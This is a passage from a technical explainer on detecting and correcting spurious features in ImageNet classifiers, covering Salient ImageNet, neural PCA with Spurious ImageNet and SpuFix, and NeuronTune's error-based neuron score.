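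Singla and Feizi kept the five highest-scoring neurons for each class. To limit costs, they studied only 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen for especially high or low accuracy. This gave 1,160 class-neuron pairs.

### What people decided

For each class-neuron pair, five Mechanical Turk workers saw the five images that activated the neuron most strongly among those the robust model assigned to the class. They also saw heatmaps made from the neuron's activation maps and the results of feature attacks on the same images. A second panel showed the name and definition of the class, links to Wikipedia and three example photographs.

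The workers then said whether the highlighted area was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. If at least three of the five chose a separate object or the background, Singla and Feizi labelled the neuron spurious for that class. Otherwise, they labelled it core. Workers also had to explain their answers. In their explanations, they used "highlighted", the questionnaire's term for the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times, but "amplified", its term for the feature attacks, only 29 times. They therefore seem to have based most of their decisions on the heatmaps.

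Singla and Feizi first defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the object's label. Workers then marked limbs as spurious for "dog", because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisable. Singla and Feizi changed the question to whether the attribute is part of the object, which made limbs core. They also added examples to the questionnaire, such as graffiti not being part of a freight car and flowers not being part of a groom.

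The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs to be spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one spurious pair. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious. These labels required 5,800 individual votes, five for each pair.

### From five images to 65

Singla and Feizi wanted the labels to cover more images than the workers had seen. For each pair of class and neuron, they selected the 65 training images of the class that activated the neuron most, about 5 per cent of the class, and used the activation maps as masks.

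To check the masks for the 160 spurious pairs, Singla and Feizi asked workers to compare heatmaps for the five images with the highest activations and the five with the lowest, out of the 65 in each set. For 152 pairs (95 per cent), a majority answered that both groups highlighted the same attribute. Workers did not check the other 55 images in each set. They judged only whether the heatmaps agreed, so the label "spurious" still depended on the first vote.

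The resulting dataset, Salient ImageNet, contains 52,521 images with masks for core features, spurious features or both.

### Adding noise to spurious regions

If a standard model uses a region, corrupting that region should reduce its accuracy. Singla and Feizi decided against blacking regions out, because ImageNet models haven't trained on pictures with black patches and might fail for that reason alone. They added random noise instead:

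$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m).$$

Here $m$ is the mask, with values between 0 and 1, $z$ is Gaussian noise, and $\odot$ multiplies them pixel by pixel. Most of the noise falls where the neuron responds. At the strength they used, $\sigma = 0.25$, people can still recognise what is in the image.

The clearest example is the class "drake", a male duck, which a standard ResNet-50 classified with 95.4 per cent accuracy. Two of the five neurons were spurious, one of which responded to water. Adding noise to the regions these two responded to reduced accuracy by 41.5 and 46.2 percentage points, while adding it to any of the three core regions, such as the bird's head, reduced accuracy by at most 4.6 points.

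The regions received different amounts of noise because some activation maps cover more of the image than others. In another test, Singla and Feizi increased $\sigma$ for the core regions until the total noise was about the same. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for one core and one spurious neuron in each class.

| Class | Core region, σ = 0.25 | Core region, similar amount of noise | Spurious region, σ = 0.25 |
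|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 4.6 | 16.9 | 46.2 |
| Ostrich | 0.0 | 6.2 | 20.0 |
| Proboscis monkey | 6.2 | 15.4 | 32.3 |
| House finch | 3.1 | 60.0 | 24.6 |
| Coucal | 0.0 | 41.5 | 27.7 |
| Jacamar | 0.0 | 38.5 | 21.5 |

The result for drakes still holds, but for house finches, coucals and jacamars the core region matters more. Singla and Feizi show 15 classes in this way. The spurious region clearly has the larger effect in 11 of them, and the two effects are nearly equal for the bulbul. They had also reported that in 34 of the 93 classes, some spurious region caused a drop at least 20 points larger than some core region did. They based that count on the unequal amounts of noise, so it probably overstates how often the model depends more on spurious regions.

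The test also shows why a spurious label alone is weak evidence that a standard model relies on the feature. The neuron with the highest importance score for "bullet train" was spurious, but adding noise to its region lowered the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by only 1.5 points, or one image out of 65. For "sandbar", adding noise to a spurious region lowered accuracy by 60 points.

Singla and Feizi then combined all the spurious masks for an image into one and did the same for the core masks. They tested four standard models with several levels of noise in each region. Overall, accuracy fell by similar amounts for both kinds of region, so they concluded that none of the models distinguished much between core and spurious features.

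### All 1,000 classes

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, had workers judge the neurons for the other 768 classes. The combined dataset has 5,000 class-neuron pairs, of which 630 are spurious, and 357 classes have at least one spurious neuron. The share of spurious pairs was 12 per cent in the new classes, close to the 14 per cent in the first 232, so choosing classes with extreme accuracy had not distorted the original result much.

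The larger study also shows that whether a neuron is spurious or core depends on the class. One neuron that seems to respond to mountains is spurious for "alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot" but core for "valley" and "volcano". Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Spuriosity Rankings* that 63.8 per cent of the spurious features are core for some other class.

The masks became less reliable with more images per neuron. This time workers checked a sample from the 260 images with the highest activations, instead of the top 65. They confirmed that the heatmaps highlighted the same attribute for 96.5 per cent of the core pairs but only 86.8 per cent of the spurious ones.

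Singla and colleagues also found problems with the original comparison between core and spurious regions. The two accuracy figures came from different images, since far more classes have core masks than spurious masks. The masks could overlap, so noise meant for the background sometimes covered part of the object.

Their revised test uses the same images for both measurements. It enlarges the core mask, which often misses parts of the object, and counts everything outside it as spurious. Let $a_C$ be the accuracy with noise outside the core region, $a_S$ the accuracy with noise on the core region, and $\bar a$ the average of the two. Relative core sensitivity is

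$$\text{RCS} = \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}.$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average, so a model that withstands noise well in general doesn't get a misleading score. A ResNet-50 that Singla and colleagues trained in the standard way had accuracies of 52.0 and 12.1 per cent, a gap of 39.9 points. The largest possible gap is 64.1 points, so its score is about 0.62.

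Across 42 pretrained models, the average score was 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers. Positive scores mean noise on the core region did more damage than noise elsewhere, so these models seem to rely more on core features, contrary to what the first test suggested. But the area outside the core mask includes background that no model uses, so noise there would have little effect. This probably makes models look less dependent on spurious features than they are.

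### Sorting images instead of corrupting them

Moayeri and colleagues used the same 630 labels without altering any images. For each image, they calculated a spuriosity score, which measures how strongly it activates the neurons that workers judged spurious for its class:

$$\text{spuriosity}_k(x) = \frac{1}{|N_k|}\sum_{j\in N_k}\frac{\phi_j(x)-\mu_{jk}}{s_{jk}}.$$

$N_k$ is the set of spurious neurons for class $k$, and $\mu_{jk}$ and $s_{jk}$ are the mean and standard deviation of neuron $j$'s activation over images of that class. For example, images of otters in water score high, while images of otters on land score low. Singla and Feizi then compared accuracy on the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring validation images of each class.

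Moayeri and colleagues tested 89 models, and all of them did worse on the low-scoring images, by 10 to 30 percentage points on average. The models also tended to have large gaps on the same classes, with a mean correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. The researchers infer that the training data influence this bias much more than the training method does. This also supports using the neurons of one robust model to study others. The gaps are weaker evidence about any single cue, since pictures without the usual background may be harder for other reasons, such as an unusual pose.

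In 15.7 per cent of the classes, the models did better when the spurious cue was weak. The average difference for "car wheel" was 54.2 points. High-spuriosity pictures of car wheels often show most of the car, and the body of a car is a core feature of several other ImageNet classes.

The rankings can also help correct a model. Moayeri and colleagues retrained the last layers of five models on the 100 lowest-scoring training images from each of the 357 classes. The accuracy gap fell below 5 points, while validation accuracy dropped by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on randomly chosen images from the same classes didn't close the gap.

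The noise test and the rankings give conflicting results for CLIP, a family of models that learn by matching images to captions and can classify ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet's labels. In the noise test, CLIP transformers used this way had the lowest relative core sensitivity of any model tested. But on images with weak spurious cues, CLIP models did better than their accuracy on the other images would predict. Moayeri and colleagues object that corrupted images are unlike the data a model was trained on, which may explain part of the conflict. It is hard to tell from these results how much CLIP relies on spurious features.

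### What five neurons and a heatmap can miss

In their first study, Singla and Feizi found at least 19 spurious neurons at each of the five importance ranks, and more at ranks four and five than at the top. They suggest that a thorough search may need to include lower-ranked neurons.

The top five neurons probably account for only part of the decision in a network like Wong and colleagues' robust ResNet-50. With its original last layer, that network had an accuracy of 61.2 per cent. Accuracy was 29.0 per cent when they kept only the ten neurons with the largest weights for each class, and 34.7 per cent when they removed those ten and kept the rest. The comparison is rough because ranking neurons by weight can give a different order from ranking them by importance.

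Sorting images by a neuron's activation can help with attributes such as gender or race, which heatmaps don't show well. Moayeri and colleagues kept the robust ImageNet network fixed and fitted a new last layer to classify hair colour in CelebA. For some important neurons, the heatmaps highlighted faces instead of hair but didn't show which property of the face mattered. The researchers then compared the images with the highest and lowest activations and saw that the two groups differed in skin colour. They used the same approach to find neurons that respond to the background in Waterbirds, without any new robust training.

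People can also have trouble naming what a single neuron responds to. In the Barlow study, four of the 14 practitioners couldn't describe the feature in one of their two examples, in some cases because the neuron responded to several things, such as sky and wires. Neuhaus and colleagues had people inspect combinations of neurons rather than single neurons.

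## How did Neuhaus et al. find harmful spurious features?

Neuhaus and colleagues looked for harmful spurious features, which can trigger a prediction on their own. A classifier that has recognised a hummingbird may become more confident because it also detects a feeder. People use context in a similar way, and the researchers don't count this as harmful. They calculated candidate features from the penultimate layer and then had people judge each one.

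### Two kinds of harm

In a spurious class extension, the classifier assigns a class to images that contain the spurious feature but not the class object. For instance, it labels images of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird". Someone who checks only test accuracy can easily miss such errors.

A spurious shared feature appears in two classes, but more often in one of them. In ImageNet, for example, water jets appear in pictures of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats. The classifier learns to treat the jet as evidence for "fireboat" and misclassifies many fountains that have one. Because "fountain" is also an ImageNet class, these errors can lower test accuracy, but the accuracy figure doesn't show their cause.

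The same feature can cause both kinds of harm. A picture of a feeder alone is a case of class extension, but when a bee is at the feeder, the network also confuses two ImageNet classes.

### From neurons to components

The method starts from the contributions of all neurons to the logit of class $k$, written as one vector:

$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x).$$

The entries of this vector and the constant $b_k$ add up to the logit. Neuhaus and colleagues computed the vector for every training image of the class and took the mean, $\bar\psi_k$. They then calculated how the contributions vary around that mean:

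$$C = \sum_{s \in I_k} \big(\psi_k(x_s) - \bar\psi_k\big)\big(\psi_k(x_s) - \bar\psi_k\big)^{\!\top},$$

where $I_k$ is the set of training images of class $k$. The eigenvectors of this matrix, $v_1, \dots, v_D$, are perpendicular directions of length 1. The first is the direction in which the contributions vary most, the second has the most variation among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. This is principal component analysis, and the researchers call their version class-wise neural PCA. Multiplying by the weights first means that a neuron matters only as far as it affects this class. A neuron that varies a great deal but has almost no weight for "hummingbird" has little influence on the result.

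Any vector is the sum of its projections onto the eigenvectors, so

$$\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k = \sum_{l=1}^{D} \langle \psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k,\, v_l\rangle\, v_l .$$

Adding up the entries on both sides turns this into a statement about the logit. Let $t_l$ be the sum of the entries of $v_l$. The contribution of component $l$ is then

$$\alpha_l^{(k)}(x) = t_l\; v_l^{\top}\big(\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k\big),$$

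and the logit becomes

$$f_k(x) = c_k + \sum_{l} \alpha_l^{(k)}(x).$$

The constant $c_k$ is $b_k$ plus the sum of the entries of $\bar\psi_k$. It is the same for every image, so $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ is the contribution of component $l$ to the logit, relative to the class average. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, but reversing it changes the sign of both factors in $\alpha_l^{(k)}$, so the contribution stays the same. If the entries of $v_l$ sum to zero, the component contributes nothing to the logit, however much the images vary along it.

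### Why variance finds the feeder

In the invented hummingbird example, a feeder contributes 3.0 in 15 per cent of the training images and nothing in the rest. Its mean contribution is only 0.45, but its variance is $3.0^2 \times 0.15 \times 0.85 = 1.15$. The plumage contributes 2.4 on average with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its variance is 0.04.

Singla and Feizi's importance score, a mean contribution, is much higher for the plumage than for the feeder, but the feeder's variance is almost 29 times the plumage's. Many harmful features are probably strong in only a small part of the class, which gives them a low mean but a high variance.

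If the two contributions vary independently, each neuron is its own component. The constant part of the logit is then $2.4 + 0.45 = 2.85$, and the logits from the earlier example split as follows.

| Invented image | Constant part | Plumage component | Feeder component | "Hummingbird" logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird at a feeder | 2.85 | 0 | 2.55 | 5.40 |
| Hummingbird alone | 2.85 | 0 | −0.45 | 2.40 |
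| Bee at a feeder | 2.85 | −2.28 | 2.55 | 3.12 |

A component can also capture a signal spread over several neurons. If two neurons each contributed 1.5 when a feeder was visible, neither would look especially important. But their contributions would rise together, so neural PCA would combine them into one component, which would again contribute 2.55.

Selecting features by variance can also fail. If every training image contained a feeder that always contributed 3.0, the variance of that contribution would be zero, and neural PCA would miss the feeder even though its mean contribution was larger than the plumage's. Neuhaus and colleagues say they were mainly interested in classes where only a small portion of the training images contains the spurious feature, which is where their method has the advantage.

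### Starting from a grey image

The training images with the highest $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ for the feeder component usually contain a hummingbird too, so they can't show whether the feeder would be enough by itself. The researchers therefore generated a new image for each component. They started from a uniformly grey image $g$ and changed it to make the component's contribution as large as possible:

$$z_l^{(k)} = g + \underset{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le 30}{\mathrm{argmax}}\; \alpha_l^{(k)}(g+\delta).$$

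The limit of 30 keeps the changes small. If they were spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each colour value could change by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Singla and Feizi's feature attack amplifies what is already in a photograph. The grey image, by contrast, contains neither a bird nor a feeder, so anything that appears in it comes from the model. For the second component of "hummingbird", a feeder appeared without a bird. Like the feature attack, this step requires a robust model, and Neuhaus and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained to resist several types of adversarial change.

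That network has 2,048 components for each class, but their variances fall off quickly. The researchers generated images for the 128 components with the highest variance, then kept the ten whose images the model gave the highest probability of belonging to the class. The second step favours harmful features. The optimisation raised only one component's contribution, not the class probability, so a high probability suggests that the feature the component responds to can be enough for the model to predict the class. This is not proof, because the generated image may also activate other components of the class.

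### What the labellers decided

Many of the ten components respond to the class object itself, and neither their variance nor the class probability separates these from the spurious ones. A machine learning researcher therefore looked at all ten for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The screen showed the generated image, the five training images with the highest contribution from the component, and GradCAM heatmaps for all six. The labeller marked a component as spurious if three conditions held:

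- The generated image mainly showed an object that doesn't belong to the class.
- The five training images consistently contained this object.
- The heatmaps mostly highlighted something other than the class object.

The labeller spent about 45 seconds on each class, or less than five seconds per component, and about 13 hours on all of ImageNet. The labeller marked 337 components. A second person checked these and removed those they disagreed with, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes. The second person reviewed only the marked components, so they couldn't recover features that the first labeller had missed.

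### The Spurious ImageNet dataset

Generated images are limited evidence of how a model treats photographs, so the researchers searched for real photographs that show a spurious feature without the class object. They ranked the 9 million photographs in OpenImages, a public collection, by the component's contribution. Among the top-ranked images for "hummingbird", they found 77 without a hummingbird that the robust model and three standard classifiers all assigned to that class. For "freight car", whose spurious feature is graffiti, they found 179 such images.

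OpenImages has few pictures of hummingbird feeders, so many of the 77 pictures showed red flowers instead, and the researchers added feeder pictures from the photo site Flickr. The image generated for this component also had features of red flowers. The name "feeder" therefore only partly describes what the component responds to.

For the Spurious ImageNet dataset, Neuhaus and colleagues chose 100 of the 322 features, each from a different class, and collected 75 photographs of each feature. Two people had to agree that a photograph showed the feature but not the class object, and at least two of the four classifiers had to predict the class.

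The dataset's score compares these photographs with ImageNet validation images that do contain the class object. Let $p_k$ be the probability that a model gives to class $k$, $x^+$ a random validation image of the class and $x^-$ a random photograph with only the spurious feature. The score is the area under the curve, or AUC, which equals

$$\text{AUC}_k = \Pr\big[\,p_k(x^+) > p_k(x^-)\,\big]$$

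if there are no ties. A model that doesn't rely on the feature should score close to 1. At 0.5, it can't separate a feeder from a hummingbird any better than chance. The table gives the mean over the 100 classes, and its last column shows the result after SpuFix, the correction described below.

| Model | Data before ImageNet training | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC | Mean AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
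| Robust ResNet-50 used for detection | none | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| Singla and Feizi's robust ResNet-50 | none | 57.9% | 0.651 | 0.764 |
| ResNet-50 | none | 81.2% | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| ConvNeXt-L | none | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | none | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | none | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
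| ViT-L CLIP | LAION-2B | 88.2% | 0.912 | 0.914 |

Standard classifiers also respond to features that people found in a robust one, so Neuhaus et al. conclude that the training set is the main cause. More accurate models tend to have higher AUCs, but there are clear exceptions, such as ConvNeXt-L without extra data, which is more accurate than the standard ResNet-50 but has a lower AUC.

Models first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, do better. A plausible reason is that bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus are classes in that collection, so the model has to distinguish them from hummingbirds, flagpoles and koalas. Some of the benefit disappears after further training on the standard 1,000 classes, with ConvNeXt-L's mean AUC falling from 0.943 to 0.910. Part of the loss may occur because the final model no longer has a "flag" class. In Neuhaus and colleagues'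 results, Swin-B instead rose from 0.808 to 0.877, although they describe the same decline for Swin transformers.

A model can have a high AUC and still misclassify most of the photographs. Suppose it gives every real quill a probability of 0.95 and every page of handwriting a probability of 0.8. The AUC is 1, yet the model labels all the pages "quill". Something similar happened with the ConvNeXt-L trained on ImageNet-21k. Its AUC for "quill" was 0.93, but it classified more than 70 per cent of the handwriting photographs as quills. For "puck", the AUC was 0.69 and the error rate was 100 per cent. Pucks are often tiny or invisible in the photographs, and the researchers believe the model learned only the players and the rink.

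### How the selection affects the scores

Every photograph in the dataset had already misled at least two of four classifiers, so the scores don't measure how often feeders or graffiti cause errors in ordinary use. Even if only one in a hundred feeder pictures misled two classifiers, a large enough search would find 75 that did.

The rule could also have lowered the scores of the four classifiers used in the selection, compared with other models. There is little sign of this within model families. ConvNeXt-B, which was used, scored 0.802, and ConvNeXt-L, which was not, scored 0.803. Singla and Feizi's robust network was not used either, but it scored almost as low as the robust network that was. However, related networks often make the same mistakes, so the rule may have lowered the scores of whole families.

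All four classifiers were trained on ImageNet. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* raises a general objection to test sets curated with such models. These sets capture ImageNet's spurious features and may not reflect how much CLIP models rely on correlations in their own training data. A CLIP model's score of 0.912 on Spurious ImageNet is therefore weak evidence about other shortcuts it may use.

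Neuhaus and colleagues also ran a small test on photographs they collected without using model predictions or component values. They took ten each of bird feeders, buildings by canals and US flags. The robust model labelled six of the feeder photographs "hummingbird", eight of the canal photographs "gondola" and seven of the flag photographs "flagpole". These 21 errors in 30 photographs show that the three features often mislead the robust model. But the test covers only three classes, and they ran it on the robust model, so it doesn't show how often standard classifiers make the same errors.

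### SpuFix

Because the logit is a sum over components, the researchers could reduce the influence of a spurious component without retraining the network. SpuFix sets a spurious component's contribution to zero whenever it is positive and leaves negative contributions as they are. The corrected logit is

$$\hat f_k(x) = c_k + \sum_{l \notin \mathcal S_k} \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \sum_{l \in \mathcal S_k} \min\{0,\, \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)\},$$

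where $\mathcal S_k$ is the set of spurious components for class $k$ and $c_k$ is the same constant as before.

For the bee at the feeder, the feeder component contributes 2.55 to the "hummingbird" logit, so removing it lowers the logit from 3.12 to 0.57. The "bee" logit is 2.5, so the classifier now correctly predicts "bee". For the hummingbird at a feeder, the "hummingbird" logit falls from 5.40 to 2.85. For the hummingbird alone, the feeder component is negative, so the logit stays at 2.40.

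The feeder still contributes 0.45 of the 0.57 logit, and the plumage neuron contributes the other 0.12. SpuFix removes only the part of a feature's contribution above the class average, so it works well for rare features and less well for common ones. If 90 per cent of the training images had a feeder, its average contribution would be 2.7, and SpuFix would remove only 0.3 of the 3.0.

On the robust model, SpuFix raised the mean AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and improved 95 of the 100 classes. The AUC for "bookshop" rose from 0.332 to 0.932. An AUC of 0.332 means that the model usually gave "bookshop" a higher probability for a storefront without a bookshop than for a real bookshop. ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points. Neuhaus and colleagues don't regard this as a real loss, because some of the newly misclassified test images no longer show the class object, such as a balance beam,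 after cropping. The model could have classified those images correctly only from the object's surroundings.

SpuFix reduces the same component values that were used to rank the photographs for the dataset, which could exaggerate the improvement. The 30 independently collected photographs avoid this problem, and on these the robust model's errors fell from 21 to 7.

To apply SpuFix to another network, the researchers looked for a matching direction in that network's weighted representation $\tilde\psi_k$. They chose the direction whose values have the highest covariance with the original component's contributions over the training images of the class:

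$$b_l^{(k)} = \frac{\sum_{s \in I_k} \big(\tilde\psi_k(x_s) - \bar{\tilde\psi}_k\big)\,\alpha_l^{(k)}(x_s)}{\big\lVert \sum_{s \in I_k} \big(\tilde\psi_k(x_s) - \bar{\tilde\psi}_k\big)\,\alpha_l^{(k)}(x_s)\big\rVert_2}.$$

For the original network, the formula gives back the eigenvector $v_l$. In a different network, the matched directions for one class may not be perpendicular, so subtracting them one by one could remove the part they share twice. Neuhaus et al. avoided this by first fitting all the directions jointly to the representation with least squares.

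The improvement is much smaller for stronger models. The standard ViT-B's AUC rose from 0.850 to 0.859, and that of the ConvNeXt-L with extra training data rose from 0.910 to 0.913. Having less room to improve only partly explains this, because SpuFix closed about 36 per cent of the gap between the robust model's AUC and a perfect score, but only 6 per cent of the gap for the standard ViT-B. Transferring the correction to another network doesn't always weaken it, since Singla and Feizi's robust network improved from 0.651 to 0.764. Matching may work better between two robust networks with the same architecture.

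Larger networks may also encode one feature in several directions. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to correct a linear classifier on top of a fixed network: removing the spurious direction from the representation and refitting the classifier, or training the classifier on edited images in which only the spurious feature had changed. On a version of CelebA with a very strong correlation between hair colour and gender, removing the direction eliminated 22.6 per cent of the remaining error, and training on edited images eliminated 70.6 per cent. Bender and colleagues attribute the difference to redundant directions that remain after the removal. They did not test SpuFix, which doesn't refit the classifier, but redundancy could limit it in the same way.

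SpuFix also leaves open how a classifier behaves when the core feature is small or in an unusual place. *Corner Cases* (2025) notes that researchers know less about how well such corrections work then.

### Comparison with Singla and Feizi

Neuhaus et al. found 322 spurious features in 233 of the 1,000 classes, while people using Singla and Feizi's method found 630 in 357 classes. These totals don't show which method is more sensitive, because the two groups counted different things.

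| | Singla and Feizi | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people inspect | single neurons | combinations of neurons |
| How the method ranks candidates | mean contribution | variance, then class probability of the generated image |
| Candidates per class | 5 | 10 |
| Starting point of the visualisation | training photographs | grey image |
| Who decides | majority of five online workers | two people who must agree |
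| Target | any spurious feature | harmful spurious features |

The methods also test a model's reliance in different ways. Singla and Feizi's noise test checks whether the model needs the feature to recognise the object. Neuhaus and colleagues tested whether the feature is enough for the prediction by showing it without the object. A model can pass one test and fail the other. In the invented example, the model may recognise the hummingbird from its plumage, so noise on the feeder would do little harm, but the feeder alone can still trigger the wrong answer. Conversely, a model may struggle to recognise a duck without water even if it never classifies an empty lake as a duck.

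The two lists overlap only partly. The earlier work reported no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including "hummingbird", "koala" and "freight car". But this comparison favours neural PCA, because neural PCA supplied the dataset's features. Since at least 46 of neural PCA's 233 classes are missing from the earlier list of 357, the lists share at most 187 classes, and at least 170 of the 357 are missing from neural PCA's list. Some of those classes may have spurious features that aren't harmful, and neural PCA may have missed others.

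For a fairer comparison, Neuhaus and colleagues computed the top five components on Singla and Feizi's robust network and compared them with the top five neurons. They took the five training images that most activated each component or neuron and measured how similar these were to the images for the other four. By three measures, the images differed more between components than between neurons. The neurons also shared identical images more often, with 28 identical pairs in the worst class, compared with 10 for the components.

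In the class "groom", four of the five neurons responded to almost the same pictures, but the workers labelled three of them spurious and one core, mostly by votes of three to two. The components for this class separated brides, ceiling lights and trees. For "English foxhound", two components responded to a white fence, but the top neurons did not.

These results are good evidence that the first five components cover more kinds of image than the first five neurons, but weaker evidence that neural PCA finds more of the existing spurious features, because nobody has a complete list of them. The similarity measures are designed to recognise altered copies of an image, and the researchers acknowledge that larger distances may not mean much. Inspecting more neurons per class might also have found the missing features, but it would have required more labelling.

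### Later uses

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used Spurious ImageNet to test methods that flag images belonging to none of the known classes. Their method, SPROD, compares an image's representation with several average representations for each class. With a ResNet-50, SPROD reached an AUC of 0.853, against 0.831 for a method that uses only the highest class probability. When they set SPROD's threshold to accept 95 per cent of real class images, it also accepted 58 per cent of images with only the spurious feature. In the penultimate layer, many images without the class object are apparently about as close to the class as images that contain it.

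*SpurLens* used the same 100 classes to examine five multimodal language models, which take both images and text as input. GPT-4 proposed 32 possible cues for each class, and the study measured how much better each model recognised the object with a cue present than without it. For "American alligator", the largest gap was 24.7 percentage points for Llama 3.2, with lily pads as the cue, and 4.0 points for Qwen2-VL. For "indigo bunting", a bird for which Neuhaus and colleagues had identified twigs as spurious, no model had a gap above 6.7 points. A class prone to shortcuts in ImageNet classifiers is therefore not necessarily a problem for models with other training data.

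Bender and colleagues provide more direct support for one of the original findings. They fitted a linear classifier to separate ImageNet's freight cars from its passenger cars, using image representations from DINOv3, a network trained without class labels. They then edited images along many directions taken from a CLIP model's representation and ranked the directions by how often the edits changed the classifier's answer. The graffiti direction ranked third, behind one that changed the body of the car and one for rail tracks. The tracks were a new finding, and the classifier labelled even an empty track "freight car".

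They found the graffiti feature using a different network and search method but the same collection of photographs, which fits the view that the training data are the source. They also recovered the fireboat's water jet, but they had filtered the training images to strengthen that correlation, so this result only tests their method. The first author still made the final decision about which directions were spurious, by looking at the edited images.

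## Can the model's own errors replace the human labeller?

Neuhaus and colleagues needed a labeller because a neuron's contribution doesn't show whether it comes from the bird or the feeder. The model's errors may provide some of that information. Class labels are enough to find the images a model gets wrong, and a neuron that is highly active on those images probably responds to something irrelevant to their true class. Barlow had already used errors to find neurons, but people still had to decide which ones were spurious, whereas NeuronTune uses a formula to decide.

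### NeuronTune's score

Zheng and colleagues run a trained network on held-out images of a class $y$ and divide them into those it misclassifies and those it gets right. The score of neuron $j$ for that class is the difference between two medians:

$$\delta_j^y = \mathrm{Med}\{\phi_j(x) : x \text{ in class } y,\ \text{misclassified}\} - \mathrm{Med}\{\phi_j(x) : x \text{ in class } y,\ \text{correct}\}.$$

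A positive score means the neuron is typically more active when the network fails on the class. NeuronTune flags a neuron if its score is above a threshold, zero by default, for at least one class. Before computing the scores, it takes the absolute value of each activation, so that a strongly negative activation counts as a strong response.

Suppose the network in the hummingbird example misclassifies bees at feeders as hummingbirds but classifies other bees correctly. The medians in this table are again invented.

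| True class | Neuron | Median, misclassified | Median, correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | feeder | 3.0 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Bee | plumage | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Hummingbird | feeder | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hummingbird | plumage | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 |

NeuronTune flags the feeder neuron because of the bee images. The hummingbird images give no reason to flag it, since most of them have no feeder and both medians are therefore 0. The plumage neuron has a negative score for "hummingbird" because the network tends to miss hummingbirds whose plumage is hard to see.

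So the score detects a spurious feature through the class it harms, which is usually not the class it accompanies. Zheng and colleagues' Waterbirds examples fit this pattern. They looked at the three highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring neurons for each class. The highest-scoring neurons for landbirds responded mainly to water backgrounds, and those for waterbirds mainly to land. But the lowest-scoring neurons for waterbirds responded to water as well as to parts of the bird, so a low score for a class is not evidence that a neuron responds to a core feature of that class.

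### The linear model behind the score

The theoretical argument for the score uses a simplified model of the data. Each input has a core part and a spurious part, which are related to the label $y$ by

$$y = \beta^\top x_{\text{core}} + \varepsilon_{\text{core}}, \qquad x_{\text{spu}} = (2a-1)\,\gamma\, y + \varepsilon_{\text{spu}}.$$

Here $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fixed unit vectors, and the two $\varepsilon$ terms are random noise. The variable $a$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. When $a = 1$, the spurious part agrees with the label, as with water behind a waterbird. When $a = 0$, it points the other way, as with land behind a waterbird, and the sample is a counterexample to the correlation.

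The network is linear too, $f(x) = b^\top W x$, where each row of $W$ is a neuron and $b$ is the last layer. The labels are $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the network's answer is the sign of its output. Zheng and colleagues assume that the core part is much noisier than the spurious part, which makes the spurious part easier to learn. They derive that training then gives the spurious part a weight of

$$z = \frac{2p-1}{1+r}$$

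and the core part a weight of $1 - z$, where $r$ is the variance of the spurious noise divided by that of the core noise. The derivation sets the core weight from the majority group alone, so it is most plausible when $p$ is close to 1.

If $p = 0.95$ and the spurious noise is negligible, $z$ is 0.9. For a sample with label $\mu$ that follows the correlation, the average output is $0.1\mu + 0.9\mu = \mu$, which is correct. For a counterexample, it is $0.1\mu - 0.9\mu = -0.8\mu$, so the network usually misclassifies it. The average output for counterexamples has the wrong sign whenever $z$ is above 1/2, which means $p$ above 3/4 when the spurious noise is negligible.

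Most errors are then counterexamples, and most correct answers are ordinary samples. The core part is about the same in both groups on average, so it cancels when the medians are subtracted, and for the class with label $\mu$ this leaves

$$\delta_i \approx -2\mu\,\gamma^\top w_{\text{spu},i},$$

where $w_{\text{spu},i}$ holds neuron $i$'s weights on the spurious part. The score is positive if the neuron responds to the other class's cue, as a land neuron does for waterbirds.

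For the class with label $-\mu$, the same calculation gives the opposite sign. NeuronTune combines the neurons flagged for either class, so in this linear model it would flag every neuron that responds to the spurious part. The theorem justifies the score for one class at a time, but it doesn't show that the combined list will leave enough neurons to classify with.

The result also requires the network to classify almost all ordinary samples correctly. Suppose 5 per cent of a class are counterexamples and the network misclassifies 40 per cent of them, which gives 2 errors per 100 samples. For counterexamples to be the majority of errors, the network must misclassify fewer than 2 of the 95 ordinary samples, an error rate of about 2.1 per cent. On a harder task, misclassified ordinary samples would outnumber misclassified counterexamples.

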